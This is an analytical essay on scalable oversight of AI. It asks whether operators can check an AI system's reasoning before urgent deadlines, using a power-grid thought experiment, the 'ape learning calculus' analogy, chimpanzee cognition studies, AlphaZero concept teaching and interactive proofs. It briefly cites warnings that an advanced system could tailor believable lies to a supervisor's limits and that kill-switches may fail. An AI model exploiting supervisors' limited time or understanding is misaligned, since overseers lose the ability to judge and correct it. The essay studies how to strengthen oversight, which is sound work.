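# The growing gap between AI reasoning and people's ability to check it before urgent action

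## The argument and the terms it uses

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means people monitoring an AI system with the knowledge, time and power to stop or change what it does. Lawmakers and companies rely on it heavily. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act makes it a primary means of reducing risk. One worry is that AI systems may come to reason so fast, and at such length, that nobody can check their reasoning before a decision is due. People often say that explaining such reasoning to us would be like teaching an ape calculus. The problem is worst when a system recommends acting immediately, because the person in charge can't wait for someone to work through the argument.

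In late 2026 AI systems work as agents, meaning they carry out long tasks in many steps without a person directing each one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The research organisation METR keeps a running record of what agents can do, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tests behind it do not reliably measure agents' performance on software tasks that take a skilled person more than 16 hours.

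### The power-grid example

In a hypothetical case, an AI system runs a regional power grid. It asks the operator on duty for permission to cut off a district of 200,000 people within four minutes, to prevent a wider collapse. It attaches a justification that a competent engineer would need two days to check. If the operator doesn't answer, the district stays connected. Both the forecast of a collapse and the four-minute figure come from the AI system.

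The two days are the checking time, which is how long a competent person needs to judge whether an argument is sound. The four minutes are the deadline, after which the proposed action no longer helps. If two days means sixteen working hours, the checking time is 240 times the deadline. An operator who approves the action in time is therefore practising deference, which means acting on a system's recommendation without having checked its reasons. Deference can be reasonable, as when people follow their dentist's advice.

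This operator exercises oversight in a loose sense. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* defines oversight as any mechanism through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does, and the operator can override the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly requires meaningful oversight to include real-time monitoring and the ability to override where necessary. An operator who decides by flipping a coin could meet both standards, so a stricter definition is more useful here. Oversight is meaningful when the person's decision depends on whether the proposed action is right, so that the person tends to reject bad proposals.

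*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists what a reviewer needs for that: evidence in a usable form, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in, and some way to change what happens next. The grid operator lacks the time, and some real officers apparently did too. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites accounts of AI-assisted targeting in active conflict in which officers approved the system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, about the time an average adult takes to read eighty words. In these accounts, the officers mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic and did not examine how the system had classified the target.

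Researchers call the general problem of keeping stronger systems under weaker supervisors "scalable oversight", but they have used the term in somewhat different ways. Bodkin and colleagues trace two versions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used it to mean making good use of a limited amount of human oversight while training a model. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires, which shifted the concern from supervisors' limited time to their limited ability. The second meaning has become the usual one, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) extends it to systems more intelligent than humans. In this report, scalable oversight means methods that help weaker judges supervise systems that outperform them on the task.

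### The premises and the evidence for them

The argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems produce reasoning faster than before, and the reasoning grows longer.
2. The speed at which people read, and the time it takes to train an expert, barely change.
3. Some actions help only if someone takes them before a deadline.
4. So for a growing share of urgent proposals the checking time exceeds the deadline, and the person in charge answers blind, whether the answer is yes or no.

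An answer is "blind" if the person would have given it whether the system's reasons were good or bad. A refusal can be as blind as an approval. If the grid system is right, refusing lets the collapse happen, even though people tend to think of "no" as the cautious answer.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page of test results for one of 2026's leading models, gives a rough measure of speed for the first premise. The model produces about 62 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of one. At the usual rule of thumb of three English words to four tokens, a single copy produces about 2,800 words a minute. The model produced 110 million tokens while working through the firm's set of test tasks, which would take a person nearly three years to read at an ordinary pace, forty hours a week. These figures were taken at one point in time and don't show that output is speeding up.

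The evidence of a trend comes from METR's "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that this figure is growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024, but forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This evidence supports the premise only indirectly, because a time horizon measures how long a task takes to do, and some results are much quicker to check than to produce. For example, a lost key may take an hour to find but only a second to try in the lock.

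The evidence for the second premise is stronger, at least for reading. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. Nothing suggests that the figure has risen. In 1901 Huey timed twenty university students reading pages of a novel and got 321 and 355 words a minute in two sessions. Both speeds are higher than the modern average, though the group was small and select and the text was easy. Training does not seem to help much either. Brysbaert cites a 2016 review by Rayner and colleagues, which found that nobody can read above 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. At the average speed, the grid operator can read about 950 words in four minutes. That is an upper limit on how much the operator can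 check, because the people in these studies were following prose and did not have to test engineering claims.

The evidence on expertise is thinner. The professionals METR hires to time its tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, which gives some idea of how long it takes to become a competent checker. The premise may even be too optimistic about human expertise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a dilemma in which relying on AI systems undermines the expertise people need to oversee them, and Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood its concepts less well. If that holds widely, fewer people will be able to check AI reasoning as the need for checking grows.

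Some actions clearly have deadlines. It is less clear how many do, or how tight the deadlines are, because people partly choose them. A company that runs its grid close to capacity will face more decisions that must be made within four minutes than one that keeps a reserve.

The conclusion speaks of a *growing* share, which is an inference from the trends and not a measured quantity. Sienicki and Sienicki give a helpful warning here. They write the "capability-control gap" as

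$$G(t) = C_{AI}(t) - C_{control}(t),$$

where the first term stands for what AI systems in a given setting can bring about and the second for people's combined capacity to evaluate, constrain and interrupt them. If the first term grows faster than the second, the gap widens. But the two terms have no common scale, and even on an agreed scale a widening gap would not prove that control had failed, because the safeguards may have had room to spare. The reverse also holds. A gap that stays the same size may have been unsafe from the start: the grid operator could not have checked a two-day argument in four minutes ten years ago either.

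Opinions differ on whether the gap is permanent. Some think that people cannot close it, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that real-time monitoring is impossible when systems operate faster than humans can react. Others think that tools can close it, above all debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps such a judge assess a stronger model's answers.

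### Too little time, too much volume, too little comprehension

"People can't keep up" covers several different problems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) separates two of them, noting that supervision does not scale easily if an agent acts faster than a person can review its work, or works outside the reviewer's expertise. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) come close to a full list in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, where they note that checking a long proof in one go may demand more attention, knowledge or time than the reviewer has. These problems are worth separating because a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

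The grid example, as described, is a shortage of time, because an engineer could check the argument but not by the deadline. Hiring more engineers may not help. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, which many people can share. In debugging a complex system, however, each repair exposes the next fault, so the work has to happen in order. If checking the justification for cutting off the district is like debugging, 240 engineers cannot finish it in four minutes. Engineers could instead settle months ahead under which conditions the district should lose power, so that the operator only has to confirm that those conditions hold. Or the company could reduce the speed or scope of the system's own decisions to match its supervisors, as *Human-controllable AI* suggests.

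A different problem arises when there are too many requests to check. Suppose the system sent the operator four hundred requests a shift, each of which took five minutes to check. The operator could check any one of them, but checking them all would take more than thirty hours. Mitchell and colleagues write that when agents keep stopping to ask permission, users tend to develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues think that volume may overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. Extra staff help with this problem, as does sorting the requests by how much harm each could do and checking only a sample of the less harmful ones. Bodkin and colleagues also propose sampling for comprehension audits, in which independent auditors pick a piece of research work and ask the people responsible to explain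 it without AI assistance. Sampling doesn't help the grid operator who has only one request and needs to check it.

Comprehension is lacking when the reviewer would be unable to judge the argument even with hours or days to spare. The duty operator is probably in this position too, since the two-day estimate was for a competent engineer and the operator may not be one. Training would help, but it takes years. It is quicker to change what the person has to understand. A plain summary is a risky way to do this because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an explanation can be plausible without describing how the system reached its answer, and explanations tuned to sound plausible may mislead. An operator who understands a one-page summary knows what the system claims, but hardly any more about whether the sixteen hours of argument behind it are sound. Zhang and colleagues propose a more demanding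 method, in which the person asks the system a series of small questions, each with a known chance of exposing a false claim.

### What a person can check

The numbered argument moves from "the operator cannot check the argument in time" to "the operator answers blind", which follows only if the operator has no other way to judge the request. Bodkin and colleagues come close to assuming this when they write that approving AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless. Sienicki and Sienicki disagree, arguing that people need not understand every internal computation, provided that automated checks, restricted permissions and independent authorisation keep the system's activity within limits people can assess. The disagreement is easier to settle once we specify what the person is checking, and there are at least four possibilities.

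One thing people can check is the argument itself, in whole or in part. Checking part of it can be better than checking nothing, but how much better depends on the argument's structure. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who checks a schedule for conflicts by testing one of its requirements at random. If there are $J$ requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, the test exposes the fault with a probability of at least $1/J$. With a thousand requirements and a single conflict, each test has a one in a thousand chance of finding it. The organiser can raise the odds by testing more requirements, but this takes more effort and creates more chances to reject a sound schedule by mistake.

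People can also check a conclusion independently, without working through the argument for it. The Riemann proof is a recent example. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer program checks every step. Someone reading a line a second, eight hours a day, would need about 590 days to read it all. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct a day after its release. People had to judge only whether the final statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted carefully, and whether several independently written checking programs had run properly. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a draft guide for human readers, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. So people can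 know that a conclusion is true well before any of them can explain why. It is doubtful that this method would work for the grid, because the check took a day, which is 360 times the operator's deadline, and "the grid will collapse" has no agreed formal statement for a program to verify. The operator's independent checks are simpler ones, such as reading a frequency meter, running a second simulator from another supplier, or telephoning the neighbouring grid.

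The operator might instead check how often the system's earlier warnings proved right, which takes seconds if someone has kept a log. But an average is weak evidence about any single case. METR gives an example with GPT-5, an older model with a time horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks that take an expert between ninety minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It was right about half the time overall, but that rate did not hold for most of the individual tasks. A grid system with a fine record on routine switching might likewise be dependable or hopeless in a kind of collapse it has never handled, and the operator could not tell which from the log.

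Finally, the operator can check the limits on the action instead of the reasons for it: how much the system may do on this authority, how long the effect lasts, and whether anyone can undo it. If the permission covers one district for thirty minutes and the operator can restore power by hand, approving it by mistake does far less harm than mistakenly handing over the whole network. These limits apply even when the system's argument is nonsense, and people can inspect them long before any emergency. They work less well where the harm is permanent. *Regulating AI Agents* cautions that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks might not work against AI agents, and that effective oversight may be impossible where agents take consequential and irreversible actions. Cutting off a district is only partly reversible, because the operator can restore power but a patient at home on a ventilator with a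 flat battery may die within the half-hour.

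## The analogy of teaching an ape calculus

With enough training and two free days, the grid operator could follow the system's argument. People who compare AI reasoning to calculus, and its audience to apes, usually mean a worse case, in which we couldn't follow the reasoning however long we had.

It is unclear who first used an ape in the comparison. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum thread, points to a 2017 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, likens the gap between AI and people to the gap between people and chimpanzees. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls the comparison common and argues against it. Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, uses the example of teaching calculus, but to a cat rather than an ape.

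Schwartz, a physicist, was answering Krenn and colleagues, who hold that a machine that understands something should be able to pass that knowledge on to a person. According to an old idea, you don't understand a scientific concept unless you can explain it to a child. Schwartz replies that a child and a Nobel laureate have the same cognitive capacity on evolutionary timescales, so explaining something to a child doesn't show that it can be explained across a real gap in cognitive capacity. We shouldn't expect machines to be able to explain everything to us, just as nobody expects us to teach calculus to a cat.

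Schwartz's case rests partly on comparing the sizes of brains and language models. A human brain has around 100 trillion synapses and a cat's around 10 trillion, while PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, had 540 billion parameters, and such models were growing about tenfold a year. Schwartz calls this a crude estimate, and it is a poor guide to who can explain what to whom. PaLM had about a twentieth as many parameters as a cat has synapses, yet Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on scientific text, could answer college-level science questions and explain its answers.

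Schwartz's example from particle physics is more persuasive. Neural networks trained on simulated data identify top quarks from their decay products much better than methods built on known physics. Physicists can extract a few simple quantities that account for part of a network's success, but the network always does better than those quantities alone, and Schwartz expects the unexplained part to grow. This is good evidence that an explanation can leave something out. Physicists can still check the results by running the network on simulated particles whose identity they know and counting its mistakes.

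### Air conditioners and automata

Yudkowsky has another version in which the pupil is human. Someone from the tenth century, asked how people in the twentieth might cool their houses, could suggest moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but wouldn't suggest an air conditioner. Even with the exact blueprint, they would have no reason to expect it to work, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. Yudkowsky calls the twentieth century's advantage over the tenth strong uncontainability, a system's ability to find strategies that people could not recognise in advance as successful.

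Strong uncontainability varies by subject. No system can surprise us at noughts and crosses, and we know chemistry well enough to be confident that no amount of intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Human psychology leaves far more room for surprises. A power grid probably falls in between, since engineers understand its components better than how the whole network would behave in a kind of collapse nobody has seen.

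The medieval observer could still learn the missing physics, because their brain is like ours, or switch the machine on and feel the cold air. The grid operator doesn't have time to learn anything new in four minutes, and can't test the proposal without cutting off the district.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, tries to prove that people cannot fully understand some AI decisions, even in principle. "Unexplainability" means that for certain decisions no explanation is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. "Incomprehensibility" means that no person can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions. Suppose a neural network approves or rejects mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. A full list of facts and weights would be accurate but useless to the applicant. An explanation citing only the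 two most important facts would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other ninety-eight also contributed and might have changed the result.

Yampolskiy generalises this with a counting argument. There are $2^N$ strings of $N$ binary digits but only $2^N - 1$ shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If each string encodes everything that went into a decision, some decisions have no complete explanation shorter than the string itself. The counting is correct, but oversight requires much less than a complete explanation. A loan officer judging whether an applicant can afford the repayments may need only a few figures about income and debt. The missing ninety-eight facts matter more to someone studying how the network decides, for instance to find out whether it discriminates.

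Yampolskiy also treats explanations as proofs and cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which some true mathematical statements have no proof within a given formal system. But neither an AI nor a person can prove those statements within that formal system, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a gap between AI and people.

The closest comparison to the ape is with classes of automata, which are simple mathematical models of computers. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, so it can't apply the rule "some number of a's, then the same number of b's" to strings of every length. Suppose it has $k$ states and we run it separately on one a, two a's, and so on up to $k+1$. At least two of those runs, say with $i$ and $j$ a's, must end in the same state. The automaton will then process any further letters identically in both cases, so if it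 accepts $i$ a's followed by $i$ b's, it will also wrongly accept $j$ a's followed by $i$ b's. A machine with a stack on which to store the a's can apply the rule. Yampolskiy argues that people will similarly fail to comprehend some of what superintelligent systems produce.

The weaker machine here lacks memory, which can be added from outside. Adding a stack moves it up one class, and adding an unlimited tape moves it to the top class by making it a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer. People can likewise extend their memory with pencil and paper. Yampolskiy more or less concedes this, writing that humans and superintelligent systems are not in the same class in practice, "even if theoretically, given infinite time, they are".

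### A difference of degree or a difference of kind

People who use the analogy may mean a difference of degree, that we lack the time, memory or background knowledge to follow the reasoning, as the medieval observer did. Or they may mean a difference of kind, that the human mind cannot form the necessary concepts at all, like a chimpanzee looking at the air conditioner.

Philosophers debated whether minds differ in kind long before language models existed. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Colin McGinn think that every kind of mind can solve some problems but not others, and that ours is probably no exception. McGinn calls this limit "cognitive closure" and suggests that we may be unable to understand the relation between brain and consciousness. Daniel Dennett replied that apes are a poor model for our limits, because an ape can't understand the questions we ask, whereas we do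 understand the questions we supposedly can't answer.

Understanding a question doesn't guarantee that you can follow the answer. Yampolskiy gives the example of a five-year-old who asks where babies come from but couldn't follow a talk about DNA. Ten years later the same child can follow it, so the example supports Dennett if people have time to learn. The operator can ask whether the grid is about to collapse, but needs the answer within four minutes and has no time to learn how to follow it.

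Unlike McGinn, the physicist David Deutsch holds that people can understand anything that can be explained. The post *Are human brains universal* defends a similar view. It predicts that superintelligent systems will have larger working memories, faster thought and better recall, but identifies nothing useful they could do that humans could never accomplish "in the expected lifetime of the universe". Even if the claim is true, it allows people billions of years, so checking an AI's reasoning could still take far too long in an emergency.

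The argument from computers to understanding also has a gap. In principle, a clerk could carry out every operation of an AI system by hand and arrive at its conclusion without any idea why it was true. For Deutsch to be right, it must be possible to break every explanation into steps that a person can understand as well as perform. As far as I can tell, that is a conjecture about explanations, and nothing about Turing machines settles it. It would be hard to refute by example, since anyone who could describe a concept that people can't grasp would already have grasped part of it.

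A large enough difference of degree may feel like a difference of kind. One contributor to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* imagines being awake only one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual, and expects to be overwhelmed by developments after a few such days. That is a slowdown of about thirty times, whereas the checking time in the grid example is 240 times the deadline.

### What chimpanzees can learn

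Researchers have spent decades teaching apes numbers, though they have not tried calculus. At Kyoto University, a chimpanzee called Ai pressed her first key in 1978. Matsuzawa (2021) recounts in *Primate Memory* that she needed 57 daily sessions to learn symbols for eight objects, while two other chimpanzees needed 83 and 104. At age five she learned to use numerals as labels, so when shown five red pencils she could press the keys for "red", "pencil" and "5".

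A later study, *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (Muramatsu and Matsuzawa, 2023), gives a better idea of how slow the teaching is. It lasted three years and eight months and involved Ai and five other chimpanzees, all of whom already knew the order of the numerals from 1 to 9. They had to touch numerals scattered across a screen in ascending order. Each mother–child pair took part on between 477 and 630 days. Four of the six chimpanzees mastered the range from 1 to 19 well enough for a comparison with people. Ai's son Ayumu had the best single performance, touching 1 to 17 in order.

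It isn't clear that these four chimpanzees understood two-digit numbers. When shown four consecutive numerals, they were right about 92% of the time if all the numerals were below 10 or all were above it, but 81% of the time if 10 was among them. Guessing would have given 4%. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa suggest that the animals may have ignored the first digit of 11 to 19 and ordered the second digits, which works unless 10 is in the sequence. The task also tested only the order of the symbols, which can be learned without knowing what they mean, as when a small child recites "one, two, three" without yet knowing what three is.

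Chimpanzees are remarkably good at remembering what they have just seen, and people often cite memory as an advantage of AI systems. In one of the Kyoto tests, five numerals appeared for as little as 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them, and the subject then had to touch the squares in the right order. Matsuzawa reports that Ai did about as well as university students who were new to the test and that three young chimpanzees did much better. Practice improved the human scores, but according to Matsuzawa nobody has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy on a version with nine numerals. If that's right, a lack of this kind of memory isn't what keeps chimpanzees from learning calculus, and a machine that remembers more than we do doesn't necessarily have concepts we can't understand.

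Apes can also weigh reasons, within limits. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. Food was in one of two boxes. Each chimpanzee got a clue about one box, chose a box, got a clue about the other and chose again. Seeing the food was a strong clue, for example, and hearing something rattle was a weak one. The conference abstract *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) reports that in two such experiments, each with fifteen animals, the chimpanzees were significantly more likely to switch boxes when the weak clue came first (χ² = 14.03 and 20.52, both p < .001).

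404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes three further experiments. In one, the researchers took away the box with the strong clue, and the chimpanzees mostly chose the box with the weak clue over one they had seen was empty. In another, a new kind of clue changed their minds more often than a repeated clue did.

The last experiment is the most relevant here because it tested what the animals did when a reason failed. A chimpanzee heard something rattle in a box and chose that box. The experimenter then took out either a stone, which explained the noise, or a leaf, which didn't. In a visual version, the animal saw what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter revealed either a picture of an apple or a transparent screen. The stone and the picture removed the reason for the first choice without giving any positive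 sign that the food was in the other box. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports that 22 animals switched significantly more often after seeing the stone or picture than after seeing the leaf or screen (χ² = 16.27, p < .001), with no sign that the visual and sound versions differed. Those statistics rule out chance fairly convincingly but don't show how often the chimpanzees switched.

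So an ape can evaluate some arguments. It can apparently notice that a premise has failed, provided that the premise is something like a noise in a box. It may also take account of reasons it can't inspect. In another experiment reported in the same abstract, a chimpanzee chose a location and then watched a competitor make the opposite choice. It could see whether the competitor had evidence, though not always what the evidence was. The chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they had it, which looks like a sensible form of deference. This result is much shakier, with a p-value of .043.

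How well a mind does on such tests doesn't show how far it can eventually go. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, two-year-old children responded unselectively to unreliability, as dogs and pigs did, but many two-year-olds later learn calculus. Animals also can't be ranked neatly from less to more able. *Nonhuman and Nonhuman-Human Communication* describes a grey parrot, Alex, who learned the numerals 7 and 8 and their place in the sequence without seeing any sets of objects. He then worked out how many items each stood for, which no other nonhuman animal had done.

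Symbols seem to help animals think as well as communicate. Pepperberg (2020), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, cites David Premack's finding that apes who had learned symbols outperformed apes who hadn't, particularly at reasoning by analogy. But Pepperberg, who trained Alex, doubts that teaching can give an animal a concept if the animal lacks the basic capacity for it. Lacking that capacity would be a difference of kind, and the number studies are compatible with such a difference. More than forty years of work with Ai and her companions have produced no evidence that more training would get them to calculus.

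### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The other half of the analogy is about teaching, and one study tested this directly on people. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that human players don't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

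They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line that it had considered, and solved

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T,$$

where $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity at step $t$ of the preferred line, $z_t^{-}$ is its activity at the same step of the worse line, and $T$ is the length of the line. The condition picks out a direction $v$ that is at least as strongly present throughout the better line. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of its entries keeps the description short.

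Most of the directions Schut and colleagues found were of no use for teaching, and fewer than 2% passed both of their filters. The first filter kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero didn't already know it and could learn it from examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second removed 27.1% of the rest, which activity from human games could describe about as well as activity from AlphaZero's games.

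Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles built on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave the grandmasters a verbal explanation or told them which concept a puzzle belonged to.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
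| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn move that weakens the black king, then retreats the bishop and later gives up its queen for a lasting advantage. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the retreat square, and so did not provoke the pawn move. This player's score on that concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

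The improvement is encouraging, but the evidence for it is thin. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but I can't reproduce that error from their breakdown. The usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for thirteen whole-number changes that add up to eleven, with eight rises and two falls. The gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors from zero, compared with about seven using the published figures.

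A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no comparison group, so they may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, note that puzzles vary in difficulty, and call the study a proof of concept. They did run a comparison when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

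*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, went further and described AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". Thirteen concepts can't establish that, especially when the selection favoured concepts that could be taught to another network. The 97.6% figure doesn't measure what is beyond us either, because many of the rejected directions were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The study does suggest that the best human players can learn some knowledge from outside human chess, given plenty of time and worked examples. But those players were in the top 0.004% of ranked players, and a duty operator is unlikely to have comparable expertise in electrical engineering.

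### Which version of the analogy survives

The most obvious difference between people and apes is language. In the Kyoto study, six adults who had never done the task heard a single instruction, "Please touch the numerals in ascending order", and got between 94% and 100% right on sets of four. The comparison isn't fair, because they had known their numerals since childhood, but nobody had to spend months teaching them the rule with fruit rewards. An AI system and its supervisor also share a language, so the supervisor can ask what a term means or why a step follows. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* quotes Schleihauf on what makes humans special: "We give and ask for reasons." But language also makes it easier to mislead people. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced system could tailor a believable lie to the listener's particular limitations.

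People can also build on what others have worked out. Vinding argues that the gap between chimpanzees and modern humans is a "zero-to-one difference" based on symbolic language and cumulative culture, and that nothing can cross that threshold twice. Apes pass on some skills, but a researcher in PBS's *The Ape That Teaches* observes that they never seem to try to teach one another. For most of our species' history no human knew calculus either, yet teenagers with much the same brains now learn it in school.

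I think Vinding is right about the threshold we have crossed but too confident that there isn't another one. The opening of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* is more cautious. It points out that we have only one example of a species pulling so far ahead of the rest. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but leopards still kill them. It leaves open whether there is a further divide above us, because one case can't settle that.

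Writing and computers partly make up for our limited memory, much as the stack did for the automaton. People can also hand off the checking. An operator can ask a specialist whether an argument is sound, which a chimpanzee can't do. There are also proofs that a weak verifier can check a much stronger prover, and working programs that check mathematics line by line. The operator doesn't have to understand the argument personally, but someone must have arranged for a trustworthy checker before the four minutes begin.

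Finally, AI systems share much more of our learning material than apes do. Language models train on enormous amounts of human writing, so they start with many of our concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts even from AlphaZero's network, though it had no human games to learn from. This overlap may shrink if future systems learn more from their own trial and error, and AlphaZero's odder ideas show what that might look like. The overlap may also be uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't justify assuming broad abilities elsewhere, so there may be no single scale of intelligence that places apes below us and machines above.

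The evidence seems to support a difference of degree between AI reasoning and ours. There may also be a difference of kind, with some concepts that people can't understand, but nobody seems to have good evidence for it. Neither the automata nor the chess study gives an example of such a concept. A difference of degree is enough to keep an operator with four minutes from checking the system's reasoning, so the distinction matters more to the people who prepare for the emergency. If engineers lack only time and background knowledge, they can study likely collapses in advance and rehearse the arguments for cutting off a district. More study won't help if they lack the concepts, and they will have to rely on testing the system's conclusions and limiting what it can do.

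## What theory says a weaker checker can verify

An operator who can't follow a system's argument may still be able to check its conclusion, because checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. If you look for the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order, you will succeed on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. If someone tells you that 8,051 is 83 times 97, you can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the number. When two large primes have a product of 617 digits, a laptop can multiply them in a fraction of a millisecond, but nobody knows an efficient way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. RSA encryption depends on that difficulty.

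The pair 83 and 97 is a certificate, which is evidence that makes a claim quick to check. You don't need to trust whoever supplied it, because a wrong pair would fail the multiplication. In complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, yes-or-no questions with such certificates form the class NP. For each question in NP, some certificate passes the check if the answer is yes, and none does if the answer is no. The check runs in polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

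Some claims about a power grid have certificates, at least within a simulator that everyone accepts. Suppose the operator can open or close sixty switches. A setting that keeps every line within its limits is a certificate that a collapse is avoidable, and one run of the simulator confirms it. But the system's proposal to cut off the district depends on the opposite claim, that nothing less drastic will work. There are $2^{60}$ settings, more than a billion billion, and there is no obvious short certificate that all of them fail.

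### Interactive proofs

Claims like that become checkable if the checker can ask questions. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover argues for a claim, and a weaker verifier, limited to polynomial time, checks it by asking partly random questions. The proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim with a probability of at least 2/3, and sound, meaning that no prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of a false claim with a probability above 1/3. Repeating the exchange can make both kinds of error arbitrarily rare.

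For the switches, engineers would first write the rule for which settings avoid a collapse as a logical formula. They would then turn the formula into a polynomial $g$ by replacing "not $x$" with $1-x$ and "$x$ and $y$" with $xy$. For a setting that avoids the collapse $g$ equals 1, and for any other setting it equals 0. The prover's claim that every setting fails becomes

$$\sum_{x_1 \in \{0,1\}} \cdots \sum_{x_{60} \in \{0,1\}} g(x_1, \ldots, x_{60}) = 0.$$

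The verifier can't add up that many terms, so it asks for the same sum with the first switch left as a variable. The prover replies with a polynomial $s(x_1)$, and the verifier checks that $s(0) + s(1) = 0$. It then picks a random number $r_1$ and asks the prover to justify the value $s(r_1)$ in the same way, leaving the second switch as a variable. After sixty rounds, the verifier only has to check one value of $g$, with a random number in place of each switch, and it can calculate that unaided.

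A prover that lies about the total has to send a false polynomial in the first round, because the true one would fail the check. Two different polynomials of degree $k$ agree at no more than $k$ points, so the false polynomial almost certainly differs from the true one at a random $r_1$. The prover then has to support that false value with another false polynomial, and this repeats each round until the verifier's own calculation exposes the lie. If no switch appears in $g$ to more than the tenth power, and the arithmetic is modulo a prime of about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$, the chance that the verifier accepts a false total is below one in a thousand trillion.

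Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised this method around 1990, and Adi Shamir soon extended it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. One such problem is working out perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. So a verifier can check, in polynomial time, the result of a computation that might run for exponentially many steps.

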